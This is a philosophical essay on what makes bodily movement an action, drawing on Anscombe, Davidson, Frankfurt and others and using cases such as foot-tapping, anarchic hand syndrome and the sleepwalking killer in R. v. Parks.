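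Anscombe calls an agent's knowledge of her own intentional actions practical knowledge, and says that the agent has it without observation. A spectator must look at the blackboard to find out what a teacher is writing. The teacher may look to keep her lines straight, but she does not have to look to find out what she is writing. Philosophers have struggled to explain what "without observation" means in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they widely agree that this knowledge is at least not inferred from evidence, and that people know the position of their limbs in a similar way.

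Borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, Anscombe describes practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". Knowledge normally depends on the fact known, as when a passer-by knows that a wall is going up because it is going up. But a builder's knowledge that she is building a wall is part of what makes her movements the building of a wall. The usual reading takes "cause" here to mean Aristotle's formal cause, which is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as its shape makes a lump of bronze a statue. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe also thought that practical knowledge produces the movements.

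Ma uses the example of making an omelette to help show how an agent's understanding can unify the parts of an action. The cook breaks an egg, melts butter in a pan and mixes the batter. Jennifer Hornsby, whose account Ma develops, says that such parts make up one action because one intention unites them. Someone who walks down a street while eating a snack and listening to music is not performing one larger action, because no single intention covers all three activities. The parts of an action need not be continuous. A man reading the newspaper while his dough rises is still baking a loaf, although an observer who watched only his body would see no baking.

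Davidson holds that a bodily movement is an action because the right mental states cause it, and that the agent has to know what he is doing under only one description. Anscombe holds that the agent must know what he is doing under every description under which he acts intentionally. A man who intentionally poisons a household, for example, must know that he is poisoning it as well as that he is moving his arm. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Michael Kirley, 2022) quotes a passage in which she writes that without this knowledge, what happens no longer counts as the "execution of intentions".

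People do most things without telling themselves what they are doing. This is compatible with Anscombe's view, because she does not think that the agent's grasp of an action is a separate occurrence that accompanies it. The man at the pump may be daydreaming about dinner, but he still knows that he is pumping water and would say so if asked.

Philosophers dispute how far this knowledge extends. Anscombe imagines someone who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, solely by giving orders and without receiving reports. His imagination, admittedly superhuman, takes the place of perception, and he knows what is being built. Eylem Özaltun argues in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* that commentators have neglected this example and that it shows Anscombe meant knowledge of what actually happens. On her reading, Richard Moran defends the more modest thesis that the agent knows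 without observation only the description under which the action is intentional. The modest thesis is easier to believe, because if a foreman ignored the orders, the director could know what he had ordered but be wrong about what had been built.

Anscombe's demands apply to a narrower class of events than Davidson's criterion because they concern only intentional action. She does not deny that a man who knows nothing of the poison is poisoning the household. Anyone who concludes from her account that something is an agent's doing only if the agent conceives of it must add Davidson's claim that every action is intentional under some description. They must also explain how her account applies to animals, since she ascribes an intention to a cat stalking a bird, although the cat cannot answer "Why?"

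Davidson's general picture remains the more popular one. *The Priority of Intentional Action*, a paper forthcoming in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, calls it orthodoxy that an intentional action consists of an intention that causes a bodily movement in the appropriate way. The paper argues from research on infants that children grasp the concept of acting intentionally before they grasp the concept of intending, and that the second concept depends on the first. If that is right, the orthodox analysis starts from the wrong concept. But the evidence concerns how children understand what others do. Even if children recognise intentional action early, it does not follow that everyone who acts intentionally has a conception of her act.

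### The carbon copier

Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe involves carbon paper, which people once put between sheets so that the pressure of a pen on the top sheet would mark the ones below. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson describes writing heavily on a page to produce ten legible copies. He does not know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. But if he is, he says, he is certainly producing the copies intentionally. Similarly, a man can write a will to provide for his children and doubt until he dies that it will do so. If it does, he provided for them intentionally.

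Anscombe's own test gives some support to the claim that the copier must know he is making ten copies. If an agent can reject the question "Why?" by saying "I didn't know I was", then it seems that anyone who acts intentionally must know what she is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two faults in this argument. First, people use "I didn't realise" to say that something had not crossed their minds at all, so the test shows only that the action cannot be entirely outside the agent's awareness. Second, an agent can learn what he is doing from the question itself, as the copier could if someone asked him why he was making ten copies.

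Another argument holds that someone acting intentionally can properly say what she is doing, and that people can properly assert only what they know. The copier is a counterexample to the first premise, because he should not say flatly "I am making ten copies". He can properly say at most that he is trying to.

The example does not refute Davidson's own requirement, because the copier knows what he is doing under some description, although not under the one in dispute. He knows that he is writing, that he is pressing hard, and that he is trying to make copies.

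Many philosophers took Davidson's case of the carbon copier to be decisive, but some of Anscombe's followers have since answered it by appealing to the grammar of unfinished actions. A woman can be crossing the street even if a car hits her before she reaches the other side, so she can know that she is crossing without knowing that she will get across. Similarly, if the copier can check his sheets and write over them again when only five are legible, he can know that he is making ten copies even if the bottom sheet is not yet legible.

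In the remaining case, he has only one attempt, perhaps because he is in a copying tournament. Here the defenders concede that he does not know he is making ten copies, but deny that he makes them intentionally. They say that if he simply pressed as hard as he could and ten copies came out legible, the result is too much of an accident. Kirley and others have criticised this defence, and some experimental results appear to support Davidson's verdict on the original example. It also seems too strong to call the result an accident. A basketball player who makes half her long shots cannot know that the next one will go in, but if it does, she has scored intentionally.

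Other philosophers replace knowledge with belief. Partial belief is a more promising requirement than full belief, because Davidson's copier does not fully believe that he is producing ten copies but presumably thinks he has some chance of it. If he were sure that the pen could mark only three sheets, it would be hard to describe him as intending to produce ten. Davidson allows that being reasonably sure of failure may prevent someone from intending a thing. But giving a result some chance is much weaker than knowing that one is bringing it about, and an onlooker could be equally hopeful about the copies. A defender of Anscombe who settles for partial belief has given up most of what made the agent's knowledge special.

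One could also require the copier to know how to make copies, without requiring him to know that he is making them. He does know how, since he knows that one makes copies by pressing hard. This requirement is compatible with his doubts, and it helps explain why ten copies would not be a mere accident. However, a pianist still knows how to play a sonata when she is asleep, so know-how can be part of an intentional action only if the agent is using it. It is unclear that the copier can use his know-how to make ten copies unless he has ten copies in mind.

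More recent counterexamples do not involve luck in the result. John Schwenkler describes a man filling one of several cisterns, knowing that some are broken but not which. His happens to be sound. He controls the pumping and the water rises as he intends, so he is filling it intentionally. But he can say only that he thinks he is filling it, because he would have believed the same at a broken one. Juan Piñeros Glasscock considers actions that fade out gradually. A woman stirring a pot as she falls asleep, for example, passes from stirring to not stirring by steps too small for her to notice. Close to the boundary she may still be stirring intentionally, but either she is not confident enough to know it or her confidence could easily have been mistaken. Some philosophers now say only that agents normally know what they are doing, which would fit all of these cases.

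In all these examples, the agent acts intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding, but he still conceives of what he is trying to do. The copier is aiming at ten legible copies, which explains why he presses so hard. Davidson gives a reason to expect such cases when he argues that intentions are not beliefs about what one will do. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to reef the mainsail to keep the boat from capsizing. The squall and the danger are reasons for him to reef the sail, but they are not in themselves evidence that he will. Similarly, the copier can have good reason to aim at ten copies and little reason to expect them. If only eight turn out legible, he has fallen short of what he set out to do, like the shopper who comes home with margarine, but he has not misjudged anything, since he never believed that there would be ten.

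## Things people do without conceiving of them

Davidson's carbon copier has ten copies in mind, but a woman who taps her foot during a lecture may not be thinking about her foot at all. She may learn that she was tapping only when her neighbour asks her to stop. Most people would still say that the tapping was something she did. If they are right, Davidson was wrong to think that whatever a person does is intentional under some description.

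### Idle movements

In *The Will*, Brian O'Shaughnessy called such movements sub-intentional acts. Another of his examples is people moving their tongues while thinking of something else. In the first edition (1980), he held that a person does not intend such a movement under any description, but that it still comes from her will.

O'Shaughnessy also asks how a stray impulse to tap the left foot comes to be directed at that foot when the mind is absorbed in other matters. A thought is directed at its object through a concept, and he believes sight involves concepts too. But the impulse is directed at the foot without any concept, through bodily feelings and a lasting image of the body. On this account, the woman at the lecture represents her foot but need not represent her tapping as something she is doing. It is harder to say whether she represents an outcome, because idle tapping has hardly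 any outcome beyond the tapping itself.

Someone who drives while absorbed in conversation, by contrast, is distracted from his act but not ignorant of it. O'Shaughnessy says that when he turns his mind back to the driving, he knows immediately and without observation what he has been doing. If a passenger asked why he was slowing down, he could answer, whereas the woman would reject Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying she didn't know she was tapping.

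In the second edition (2008), O'Shaughnessy writes that willing, a desire to act and an intention are each essential to a bodily action. That is hard to reconcile with bodily acts that have no intention behind them, so anyone who uses foot-tapping against Davidson needs an independent reason to call it an action. One reason is that someone tapping her foot can stop as soon as she notices, whereas nobody can stop a knee-jerk reflex once it has been triggered. But people can also hold their breath at will, and few would call all their breathing an action, so being able to stop a movement is not enough to make it an action.

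Helen Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, argues that people can understand what an agent is without thinking of beliefs at all. In another paper that year, she uses sub-intentional acts to argue that philosophers include too much psychology in their accounts of action. Her evidence for the first claim includes research on infants. György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. They then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests they expected it to take the efficient route to its goal. Psychologists think infants can expect this without attributing beliefs to the circle.

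The experiment gives little support to the claim that foot-tapping is an action. Like other research on infants, it concerns how they understand what others do, and the circle appeared to have a goal, which idle tapping lacks. The ordinary judgement that the woman was tapping her foot, together with the fact that it is up to her whether she goes on, supports Steward's view better.

A defender of Davidson could reply that the tapping is not an action, and that people say "she was tapping her foot" much as they say "she was blushing". But it is sensible to ask someone to stop tapping, whereas it would be odd to ask her to stop blushing. A defender could also widen the class of mental states that can underlie an action. In *The Shape of Agency*, Joshua Shepherd (2021) holds that an agent exercises control when her behaviour serves a mental state that represents something as to be done. He leaves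 open whether urges can be states of this kind. If they can, the woman might represent the tapping through an urge to tap. However, the only evidence for the urge may be that her foot is moving, and Davidson's trivial descriptions of tying a shoelace had the same weakness.

### Habits and slips

Much of what people do each day is habitual. A man driving home from work with his mind on a meeting may change gear dozens of times, lock the car, and later be unable to remember whether he locked it. Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, reports that such behaviour has become a subject of debate because it may challenge the causal theory of action. Kalis and Ometto ask whether people do habitual things for reasons, and so whether habitual behaviour can be action.

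Defenders of the intention theory usually reply that the man intends the wider act. He means to drive home, and his gear changes are part of driving in the way that single steps are part of a walk, so he does not need a separate intention for each one. The same reply works for a pianist who plays a trill. She means to play the piece, and perhaps the trill, but she may have no thought of alternating two keys with her thumb and middle finger. Those movements are a routine that serves something she has in mind.

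This reply requires a wider act that the person would recognise. The man driving home meets this requirement, because he would say at once that he was going home and would turn round if he heard that the road was closed. The woman at the lecture does not, because she means to listen but her tapping does nothing to help her do so. Kalis and Ometto, who defend an account of habit inspired by Anscombe, also allow that people may have no practical knowledge of some of their habitual behaviour, and that such behaviour is then unintentional.

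Slips are habits or skills that go wrong. In *When the Same Action Is Not the Same Act*, Baars gives the example of the Reverend William Spooner, who is supposed to have said "our queer old Dean" when he meant "our dear old Queen". Baars points out that a speaker experiences such a slip as involuntary but experiences repeating it on purpose as voluntary, although an observer would hear much the same thing. Davidson's account covers Spooner's slip because, like someone misreading a sign, Spooner was doing something intentionally, in his case speaking of the Queen, and made a mistake in doing it.

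William James described a harder case in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Absent-minded people who go to their bedrooms to dress for dinner have been known to take off one garment after another and finally get into bed, because that is how undressing usually ends at a later hour. Such a man takes off his jacket as part of changing for dinner, but getting into bed does not serve that purpose, and he has formed no intention of going to sleep. Yet he gets into bed skilfully, pulling back the covers and lying down, and he would probably stop with some embarrassment if someone called up the stairs.

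The man did not get into bed because he wanted to sleep, though an onlooker would naturally say that he did. Peter Carruthers (2025) thinks this kind of mistake is very common. In *Illusions of Intentionality*, he argues that habitual, speeded, skilled and directly emotion-caused actions are not intentional, and that they seem intentional because people easily explain them, even their own, in terms of beliefs and desires. If he is right, "I meant to do that" is weaker evidence of intention than philosophers have supposed. But an explanation that comes easily can also be true. A man driving home who would turn round at a closed road is clearly aiming to get home, even if he changes gear out of habit. Carruthers's claim is more convincing about some habits than others, and psychologists have laboratory tests that separate habits from acts aimed at a goal.

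### Acts out of emotion

Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) is about things people do out of strong feeling and for no further purpose, such as kicking a door that won't shut, jumping for joy, or ruffling the hair of someone they love. In one example, a woman tears at a photograph of another woman she hates and gouges out the eyes. She does this because she is in the grip of hatred, and she would not have done it otherwise. She does not believe that it will hurt the other woman, and she is not trying to achieve anything by it.

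Hursthouse holds that such acts are intentional. She argues against the claim that a desire and a belief, like the pair Davidson describes, explain every intentional action. Sometimes a person in the woman's position does want to vent her feelings and believes that tearing the photograph will do it, but often people have no such plan. Insisting on one in every case means making up a belief to fit the theory.

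Michael Smith replied that a suitable desire and belief can still be found. He discussed a grieving man who rolls about in his dead wife's clothes. The man wants to roll about in her clothes and believes that he can do so by moving in this way. Smith's reply saves the theory, but only by making the desire so specific that it hardly explains anything. Most people would instead want to explain the action by the man's grief.

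These cases are less of a threat to the claim that agents must conceive of what they do. The woman with the photograph knows what she is doing and could say so, so she represents her act. She only lacks a further purpose in doing it. This fits Anscombe's account, on which "no particular reason" is an acceptable answer to "Why?" Some emotional acts are quicker and more confused. Someone who bolts from a charging dog may think only of getting away. Running is still clearly something he does, and even he seems to represent a result.

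### Fast skill

Experts often act too quickly to deliberate. Hubert Dreyfus argued from this that skilled people do not need concepts to act well when they are fully absorbed. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Although the sums kept his analytical mind busy, Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker, but master-level, player. In his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Dreyfus accused John McDowell of a "Myth of the Mental", the assumption that concepts and reasons pervade everything people do.

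McDowell answered in a series of exchanges published in 2007. He agreed that experts do not deliberate over each move or stand back from what they are doing, but held that concepts can be at work in the acting itself. When a woman catches a frisbee, she does not think about how to place her feet or close her fingers. She does, however, put into practice an idea of something to do, namely to catch this. McDowell denied that a dog catching a frisbee does the same.

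Dreyfus also cited Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to make bad throws to first base on easy plays. He could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think. Dreyfus took this to show that thinking about what one is doing disrupts skilled action. McDowell could accept the example, because Knoblauch's trouble came from attending to how he was throwing. When he threw well, he presumably still knew that he was throwing to first base.

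The experiment with Kaplan allows a similar answer. Addition may have taken up the thinking he would otherwise have used to calculate moves. But he was following an instruction to play chess, he knew that he was playing, and he could probably have said which piece he had just moved. He may have lacked awareness of why one move was better than another. So the experiment is some evidence that people can act expertly without representing their reasons, but very little evidence that they can do so without representing their acts. Dreyfus has a stronger case with the small adjustments within a skilled act, such as the closing of the catcher's fingers, though the intention theory can treat those adjustments as routines that serve the catch.

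### The anarchic hand

A few people with damage to the middle of the frontal lobes or to the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain have a hand that makes purposeful movements against their will. Neurologists call this the anarchic hand. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala described going out to dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, and her family. Her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them into her mouth. Later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her again, it grabbed the ice cream that her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and the ice cream ended up on the floor. She apologised but blamed the hand, which she said had a mind of its own.

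Mrs GP's hand had to reach the right place and close at the right moment to pick up the fish bone and carry it to her mouth, so the movements were not spasms, and something in her nervous system probably represented the bone and perhaps the result. She also knew what the hand was doing, because she was watching it, whereas the woman at the lecture had no idea that her foot was moving. Yet most people would say that the woman tapped her foot and would hesitate to say that Mrs GP took the ice cream.

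So being aware of a movement does not make it one's own. Anscombe can explain part of the contrast, since Mrs GP knew what her hand was doing only by observing it. But the woman at the lecture had no practical knowledge of her tapping either. They seem to differ in that she could stop her foot just by deciding to, whereas Mrs GP had to use her other hand. The reply that a routine serves some wider intended act does not apply to Mrs GP, because she meant to have a quiet dinner and her hand's movements did not serve that aim.

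### *R. v. Parks* and the defence of automatism

Sleepwalking raises the same problem for movements of the whole body. Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, where he killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992).

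Parks had been under great strain. He had lost money on horse races and stolen some $30,000 from his employer, who dismissed him and took him to court. But his parents-in-law had supported him, and his mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant". They were all due to discuss his problems over supper that day. Several of his relatives walked or talked in their sleep. At the trial, five doctors testified for the defence that he had been sleepwalking, and the Crown called no expert to contradict them. According to the expert evidence, a man in this state could not have intended anything, appreciated what he was doing, or stopped himself.

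The prosecution must prove a voluntary act for any crime, and a defendant who pleads automatism denies that he performed one. This differs from pleading that a killing was unintentional, because people who kill without intending to may still be guilty of manslaughter. The judges quoted Lord Denning's definition of an involuntary act from an earlier English case. It is either an act that the muscles do without any control by the mind, such as a spasm, or one that a person does while not conscious of what he is doing, such as an act done while sleepwalking. The defendant must first point to some evidence of such a state. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he acted voluntarily.

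If the state comes from a "disease of the mind", the verdict is insanity, which at that time allowed the court to order the defendant's detention. Otherwise he goes free. The Supreme Court had to decide which outcome was right for Parks. It heard that sleepwalking is very common in children, that 2 to 2.5 per cent of normal adults have done it at least once, and that one specialist knew of no violent sleepwalker who had repeated the violence. All the judges agreed that Parks was entitled to his acquittal, but two would have sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider imposing conditions to protect the public.

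The English Court of Appeal had reached the opposite result in *R. v. Burgess* (1991), where a man struck a sleeping friend with a video recorder. The doctor who thought Burgess had been sleepwalking regarded it as a pathological condition, and the verdict was not guilty by reason of insanity. The two verdicts depend on the medical evidence and on how dangerous the condition seems, not on any difference in what the two men had in mind.

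Grant and Spitz (1993), in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complain that the Chief Justice said very little about what Parks did. Parks crossed a busy Toronto highway and attacked two particular people. Grant and Spitz ask what directed his drive to the victims' house if his mind did not. One of the doctors had offered an answer, testifying that in deep sleep the part of the brain that controls thinking and voluntary movement is "effectively in coma", while older structures still handle moving about and responding to things.

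That testimony now looks too simple. When Claudio Bassetti and colleagues scanned a sleepwalker during an episode in 2000, they found increased blood flow in one region of the cortex, although large areas involved in planning showed little activity. Grant and Spitz are right that something in Parks must have kept track of the road. But a journey can reach its destination without a person directing it, as Helios 522 did when it reached Athens. All the evidence is compatible with some part of Parks's brain having represented the house while he himself had no idea he was going there.

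Shepherd's account requires that the state a behaviour serves belong to the agent and not merely to a subsystem within her, such as early vision. On this view, Mrs GP did not take the ice cream, because whatever represented it as something to grab was not a state of hers. The condition gives the right results for both her and Parks, but for now Shepherd relies on intuition about which states are the agent's own. Someone unsure whether Parks drove to the house would be equally unsure whether the state that guided him there was his.

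Grant and Spitz mention in a footnote a mother who killed her 19-year-old daughter after a nightmare in which North Korean troops were attacking the girl. The court acquitted her on the ground that the killing was not her act. If she was still under the nightmare's influence, she may well have conceived of what she was doing as fighting off soldiers. Hamlet was also wrong about whom he was killing, yet the killing was his action. So a conception of what one is doing may not be enough for action either, if it comes from a dream that the person cannot check.

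People are inconsistent about whether sleepwalkers do things. Parks told the police that it was all his fault. Lamer, while upholding the acquittal, wrote that the sleepwalker had "although innocently, committed an act of violence". In the Ontario Court of Appeal's *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* (2008), a man accused of sexual assault acknowledged from the outset that he had had non-consensual sex with the victim, but said that he had been asleep. Both defendants acted in the thinnest sense, in which acting is causing a change. The law requires more because courts must decide whom to hold responsible. Lumer notes in *Automatic Actions* that the view of action as behaviour caused by intentions underlies criminal, civil and moral responsibility as people usually understand them.

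### Velleman and Freud's inkstand

J. David Velleman holds that action comes in grades. In the introduction to *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2000), he uses a story from Sigmund Freud's *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901). Freud's sister admired his desk but told him that the inkstand did not match and that he needed a nicer one. Some hours later, as he sat down to write, Freud swept the inkstand's marble lid onto the floor and broke it. The movement seemed clumsy, but he noticed that it had missed all the more precious objects nearby. He concluded that he had smashed the inkstand so that his sister would give him a better one.

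If Freud had knocked the lid off by accident, the breaking would have been mere behaviour. In his own account, a desire for a new inkstand moved his hand in a way that tended to satisfy the desire, although he was unaware of it. Velleman calls this "activity", which has a purpose but falls short of full action. For a full action, Freud would have had to decide to get rid of the inkstand and sweep it off the desk knowing what he was doing and why.

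The evidence for Freud's diagnosis is poor, because an accidental sweep of the hand can also miss the valuable things on a desk. But the example only needs to be possible. If a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it can move a person's hand without his knowledge, then he can have both mental states in Davidson's causal account without the understanding that Anscombe requires. Freud represents the outcome, and perhaps even the means, but cannot say that he is bringing the outcome about.

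In 1992, Velleman argued that the standard causal theory leaves out the agent's part in an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that an agent can always disown the desires that move her, so those desires cannot amount to her taking part. He proposed that a desire to act in accordance with reasons could play the agent's role, because she cannot disown it. Alfred Mele replied that no desire can be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thought that someone who disowns her motive still takes part in what she does, though defectively.

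Mele's distinction suits the case of the inkstand, since it is natural to say that Freud broke it even if he did not know why. Velleman's grades suit habits, acts of emotion and skilled play, where people can understand more or less of what they are doing. The grades fit idle tapping and Mrs GP's hand less well. Idle tapping has no purpose, so it is not activity in Velleman's sense, yet it does not merely happen to the woman as a knee-jerk would. Mrs GP's hand moves purposefully, but calling its movements her activity would imply that she took part in them when she was struggling not to.

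## Guidance as the mark of action

Mrs GP could not steer her left hand while it was moving. Harry Frankfurt thought such steering is what makes a movement an action. His paper "The Problem of Action" (1978) presents the main alternative to Davidson's view that people act only when they do something intentionally, and it starts from a difficulty Davidson had already noticed.

### The climber who loses his grip

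In "Freedom to Act", Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His desire and belief have caused the movement that satisfies the desire, as Davidson's causal account requires. Yet the climber lost his grip rather than letting go.

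The climber represents the result he wants and represents loosening his hold as the means to it. So conceiving of an act is not enough for doing it, even when the conception causes the right movement.

Philosophers call causes like these deviant. In a less troubling example, which Shepherd takes from Davidson, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man did not kill him intentionally, but he did fire the rifle. In the climber's case the deviance comes earlier, between his mind and the movement of his hands, so he performed no action at all.

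Davidson responded by requiring that the desire and belief cause the movement in the right way, though he despaired of saying what the right way is. In *On deviant causal chains*, Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that nobody needs a general criterion. Frankfurt objected instead, as Aguilar (2020) explains in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, that causal theorists identify an action by states that may be over by the time it begins. While someone is acting, Frankfurt says, he is "necessarily in touch with the movements of his body". The climber is not, since he could not tighten his hands again if his companion shouted that he had found a foothold and needed only a moment more.

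This explains the climber case well, but it does not refute causal theories in general, because a cause can last as long as its effect. A driver's intention to stay in her lane, for example, can keep correcting her steering for the whole journey. Aguilar describes how John Bishop built a causal theory on this idea in *Natural Agency* (1989). In Bishop's theory, an intention sustains a movement by working within a feedback mechanism that monitors the movement and adjusts it. Causal theorists can therefore agree with Frankfurt that action requires guidance and disagree with him only about what guidance is.

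### The coasting driver

Frankfurt begins with purposive movement, which corrects for disturbances, but he denies that all such movement is action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but she does not widen them. Frankfurt therefore adds that the agent must be the one guiding the movement.

An agent can guide a movement without intervening in it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and does nothing to change either. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to step in if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

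A pilot monitoring an autopilot is in much the same position. Her hands may be in her lap, but she checks the instruments and would disconnect the autopilot if it turned the wrong way. On Frankfurt's account, she is guiding the flight. Nobody was guiding Helios 522 while it circled, because nobody was ready to override its autopilot.

An aircraft is not part of its pilot's body, however, and Frankfurt offered the car only as an analogy for how people control their limbs. Aguilar points out that an object can be separated from whoever is guiding it, whereas people are normally in direct touch with their own actions. The example shows that readiness can be enough for guidance, but not that every small bank of the wings is something the pilot does.

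Alfred Mele objected that the driver could hardly be satisfied with the car's course unless he wanted it to go a certain way. If so, that desire or intention may make the coasting his action, as a causal theorist would expect. Even if Mele is wrong about the cause, the driver seems to need some idea of where the car should be going, since otherwise he would see no reason to brake. Frankfurt's example therefore does not support the view that an agent can guide a movement without representing its outcome.

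Ezio Di Nucci argues that the guidance account conflicts with an earlier argument of Frankfurt's. In 1969 Frankfurt imagined a person who does something for his own reasons, unaware that someone else would make him do it if he wavered. The other person never has to interfere. Frankfurt concluded that the first person is responsible for what he does even though he could not have done otherwise. But if guiding an action requires being able to change its course, it is hard to see how the first person was guiding what he did.

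The conflict also affects the pilot. Suppose that an instructor behind her would reverse any correction she made. She is ready to intervene but could not do so effectively, so by Frankfurt's test she is not guiding the aircraft. That conclusion may be acceptable for an aircraft, but it is much harder to accept for a limb. A man who raises his arm surely still raises it even if a hidden device would have forced it up anyway. One could say instead that guidance depends on what actually controls a movement, but this seems to exclude the coasting driver, whose readiness to intervene never affects the car.

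Some actions are also too quick to correct. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley gives the example of a frog catching a fly with its tongue, which she compares to pointing and shooting. She concludes that guidance is too narrow to be the mark of action, and proposes that an action is a movement that the mover controls. Her account concerns actions that succeed by the agent's own standard, so the frog must in some way have set the standard that its strike meets. Kelley therefore relaxes the demand for correction but still requires the agent to have an aim, and a frog that aims at a fly presumably represents the fly, or at least the place to strike.

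### The spider on strings

Frankfurt's best-known argument against the intention theory compares two spiders. One walks along the ground. The other's legs move in a similar pattern because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. The first spider moves its legs, whereas the second merely has its legs moved. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

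1. There is a contrast in the lives of spiders between what they do and what merely happens to them.
2. The contrast in the lives of people is the same.
3. Spiders do not have intentions, and they do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention cannot explain the contrast in people either.

Aguilar describes Frankfurt's picture of agency as a gradual one, in which more sophisticated guidance makes for more sophisticated agency, from a spider spinning a web to a person casting a vote. Frankfurt held that deliberating about a vote belongs to a special kind of action and cannot be what makes something an action.

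The second premise is doubtful. The contrast between breathing and suffocating is arguably the same in fish and in people, but fish breathe with gills and people with lungs. Similarly, intentions might enable people to guide their movements, while something simpler enables spiders to guide theirs. Frankfurt could reply that he wants to know what guidance is, not which mechanism provides it. That is fair, but it leaves open that people can guide their movements only by having intentions.

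The strings also make the contrast look easier to draw than it is. In *On Action and Integration*, Robin Bianchi objects that Frankfurt fails to distinguish what happens to a creature from what happens in it. The boy's pulling happens to the spider, so a better test would be a movement that the spider's own body produces but the spider does not guide. Buehler describes such a movement in *Guidance of Visual Attention*. A jumping spider walking towards its prey steps on something toxic, and its legs contract. The spider's own body produces both the walking and the contraction, but Buehler holds that the spider guides only the walking.

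### When the whole creature is guiding

Frankfurt recognised that he had to explain when guidance comes from an agent and when it comes only from "some local process going on within the agent's body". Digestion and the widening of the pupils are such processes. He did not explain the difference in any detail, and without an explanation "guidance by the agent" is little more than another name for action.

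Aguilar argues that something in Bishop's feedback mechanism must receive information about the movement and decide how to respond. If a part of the mechanism does this, one can ask what within that part does it. If the agent's "central mental processes" do it, as Bishop also suggests, he needs to say what they are. The threat of a regress seems exaggerated, because an autopilot corrects its heading without anything inside it overseeing the correction. But for the same reason, a working feedback mechanism is not enough for guidance by an agent.

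Hyman tries to do without intention altogether. In *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), he distinguishes four dimensions of agency, which he thinks the traditional idea of the will conflated. The physical dimension concerns causing change as opposed to undergoing it, the psychological concerns desire and intention, the intellectual concerns reasons and knowledge, and the ethical concerns whether someone acts voluntarily. One dimension can be present without another. A patient who lets a dentist pull out her tooth undergoes the extraction voluntarily, although the dentist does the pulling. A woman who shifts her weight to keep her balance, without noticing or intending it, is still active.

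Hyman distinguishes what a whole animal does from what its parts do by appealing to the integration of its systems. A spider's silk glands help it spin a web, but spinning also requires its senses and motor system to work together, so Hyman suggests attributing the resulting movements to the spider as a whole. In humans, the relevant systems are the cognitive and motor systems, whose joint function is to serve the ends of the whole organism. A shrug or a laugh results from these systems working together, but a heartbeat does not.

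Bianchi accepts Hyman's general approach in *On Action and Integration* but thinks this criterion is both too broad and too narrow. When a hiker sees a snake, her cognitive and motor systems together ready her body to fight or flee, yet becoming afraid is something that happens to her. Doing a long sum in one's head is something one does, but it need not involve the motor system. Dropping the motor system from the criterion would make matters worse, because the brain's binding of a shape and a colour into the perception of one object would then count as something the person does.

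On Bianchi's revised criterion, a change counts as the whole person's doing if it results from the executive system integrating the operations of other systems. The executive system is a set of processes that hold information in working memory, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. These processes need not be conscious or be intentions. The criterion includes mental arithmetic and walking but excludes knee-jerks, gut movements and pupil dilation.

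The revision handles these cases well, but its implications for automatic reactions are less clear. Bianchi argues that it covers ducking, using the example of a boxer who keeps his opponent in mind and suppresses the urge to shut his eyes. The pilot who ducks when a bird hits the windscreen has no opponent to keep in mind. If a fast protective reflex moved her head, the revised criterion implies that she did not duck, whereas Hyman would say that she did.

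The revision also reintroduces some of the representation that Hyman's theory did without. The executive system directs behaviour partly by setting goals and keeping relevant information active. When it guides someone towards a goal, something in her presumably represents that goal. Bianchi does not make intention necessary for action, but on his view much of what people do involves representing an outcome.

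Buehler had already made a similar proposal about visual attention. In his example, a macaque searches a bush for raspberries, guiding its attention from place to place until a bright object suddenly appears and captures it. Buehler argues that the monkey's executive system controls the search but not the capture. During the search, the system keeps a picture-like memory of a berry active, and other processes use that memory to rank the places where a berry might be.

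Some of his evidence comes from experiments on people. Olivers and Eimer had participants memorise a colour, search a display for something else, and take a test on the colour. When participants could not predict whether the search or the test would come first, the memorised colour affected their searching twice as much as when they could. Olivers and Eimer inferred that they were using central resources for both tasks at once. Lavie and colleagues found that people looking for a target shifted their attention to distractors more often if they also had to do sums or generate random numbers, which suggests that they normally use the same resources to ignore distractors.

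These results, though from narrow laboratory tasks, support a link between executive control and guided attention. They also suggest that an agent can represent an outcome without representing its own act. In Buehler's account, the macaque needs a picture of a berry to search for one, but doesn't need a thought about searching. One commentator on the paper doubted that we understand the executive system any better than guidance. That doubt is reasonable, but psychologists can at least test for switching, remembering and inhibiting, while Frankfurt's account gave them nothing to measure.

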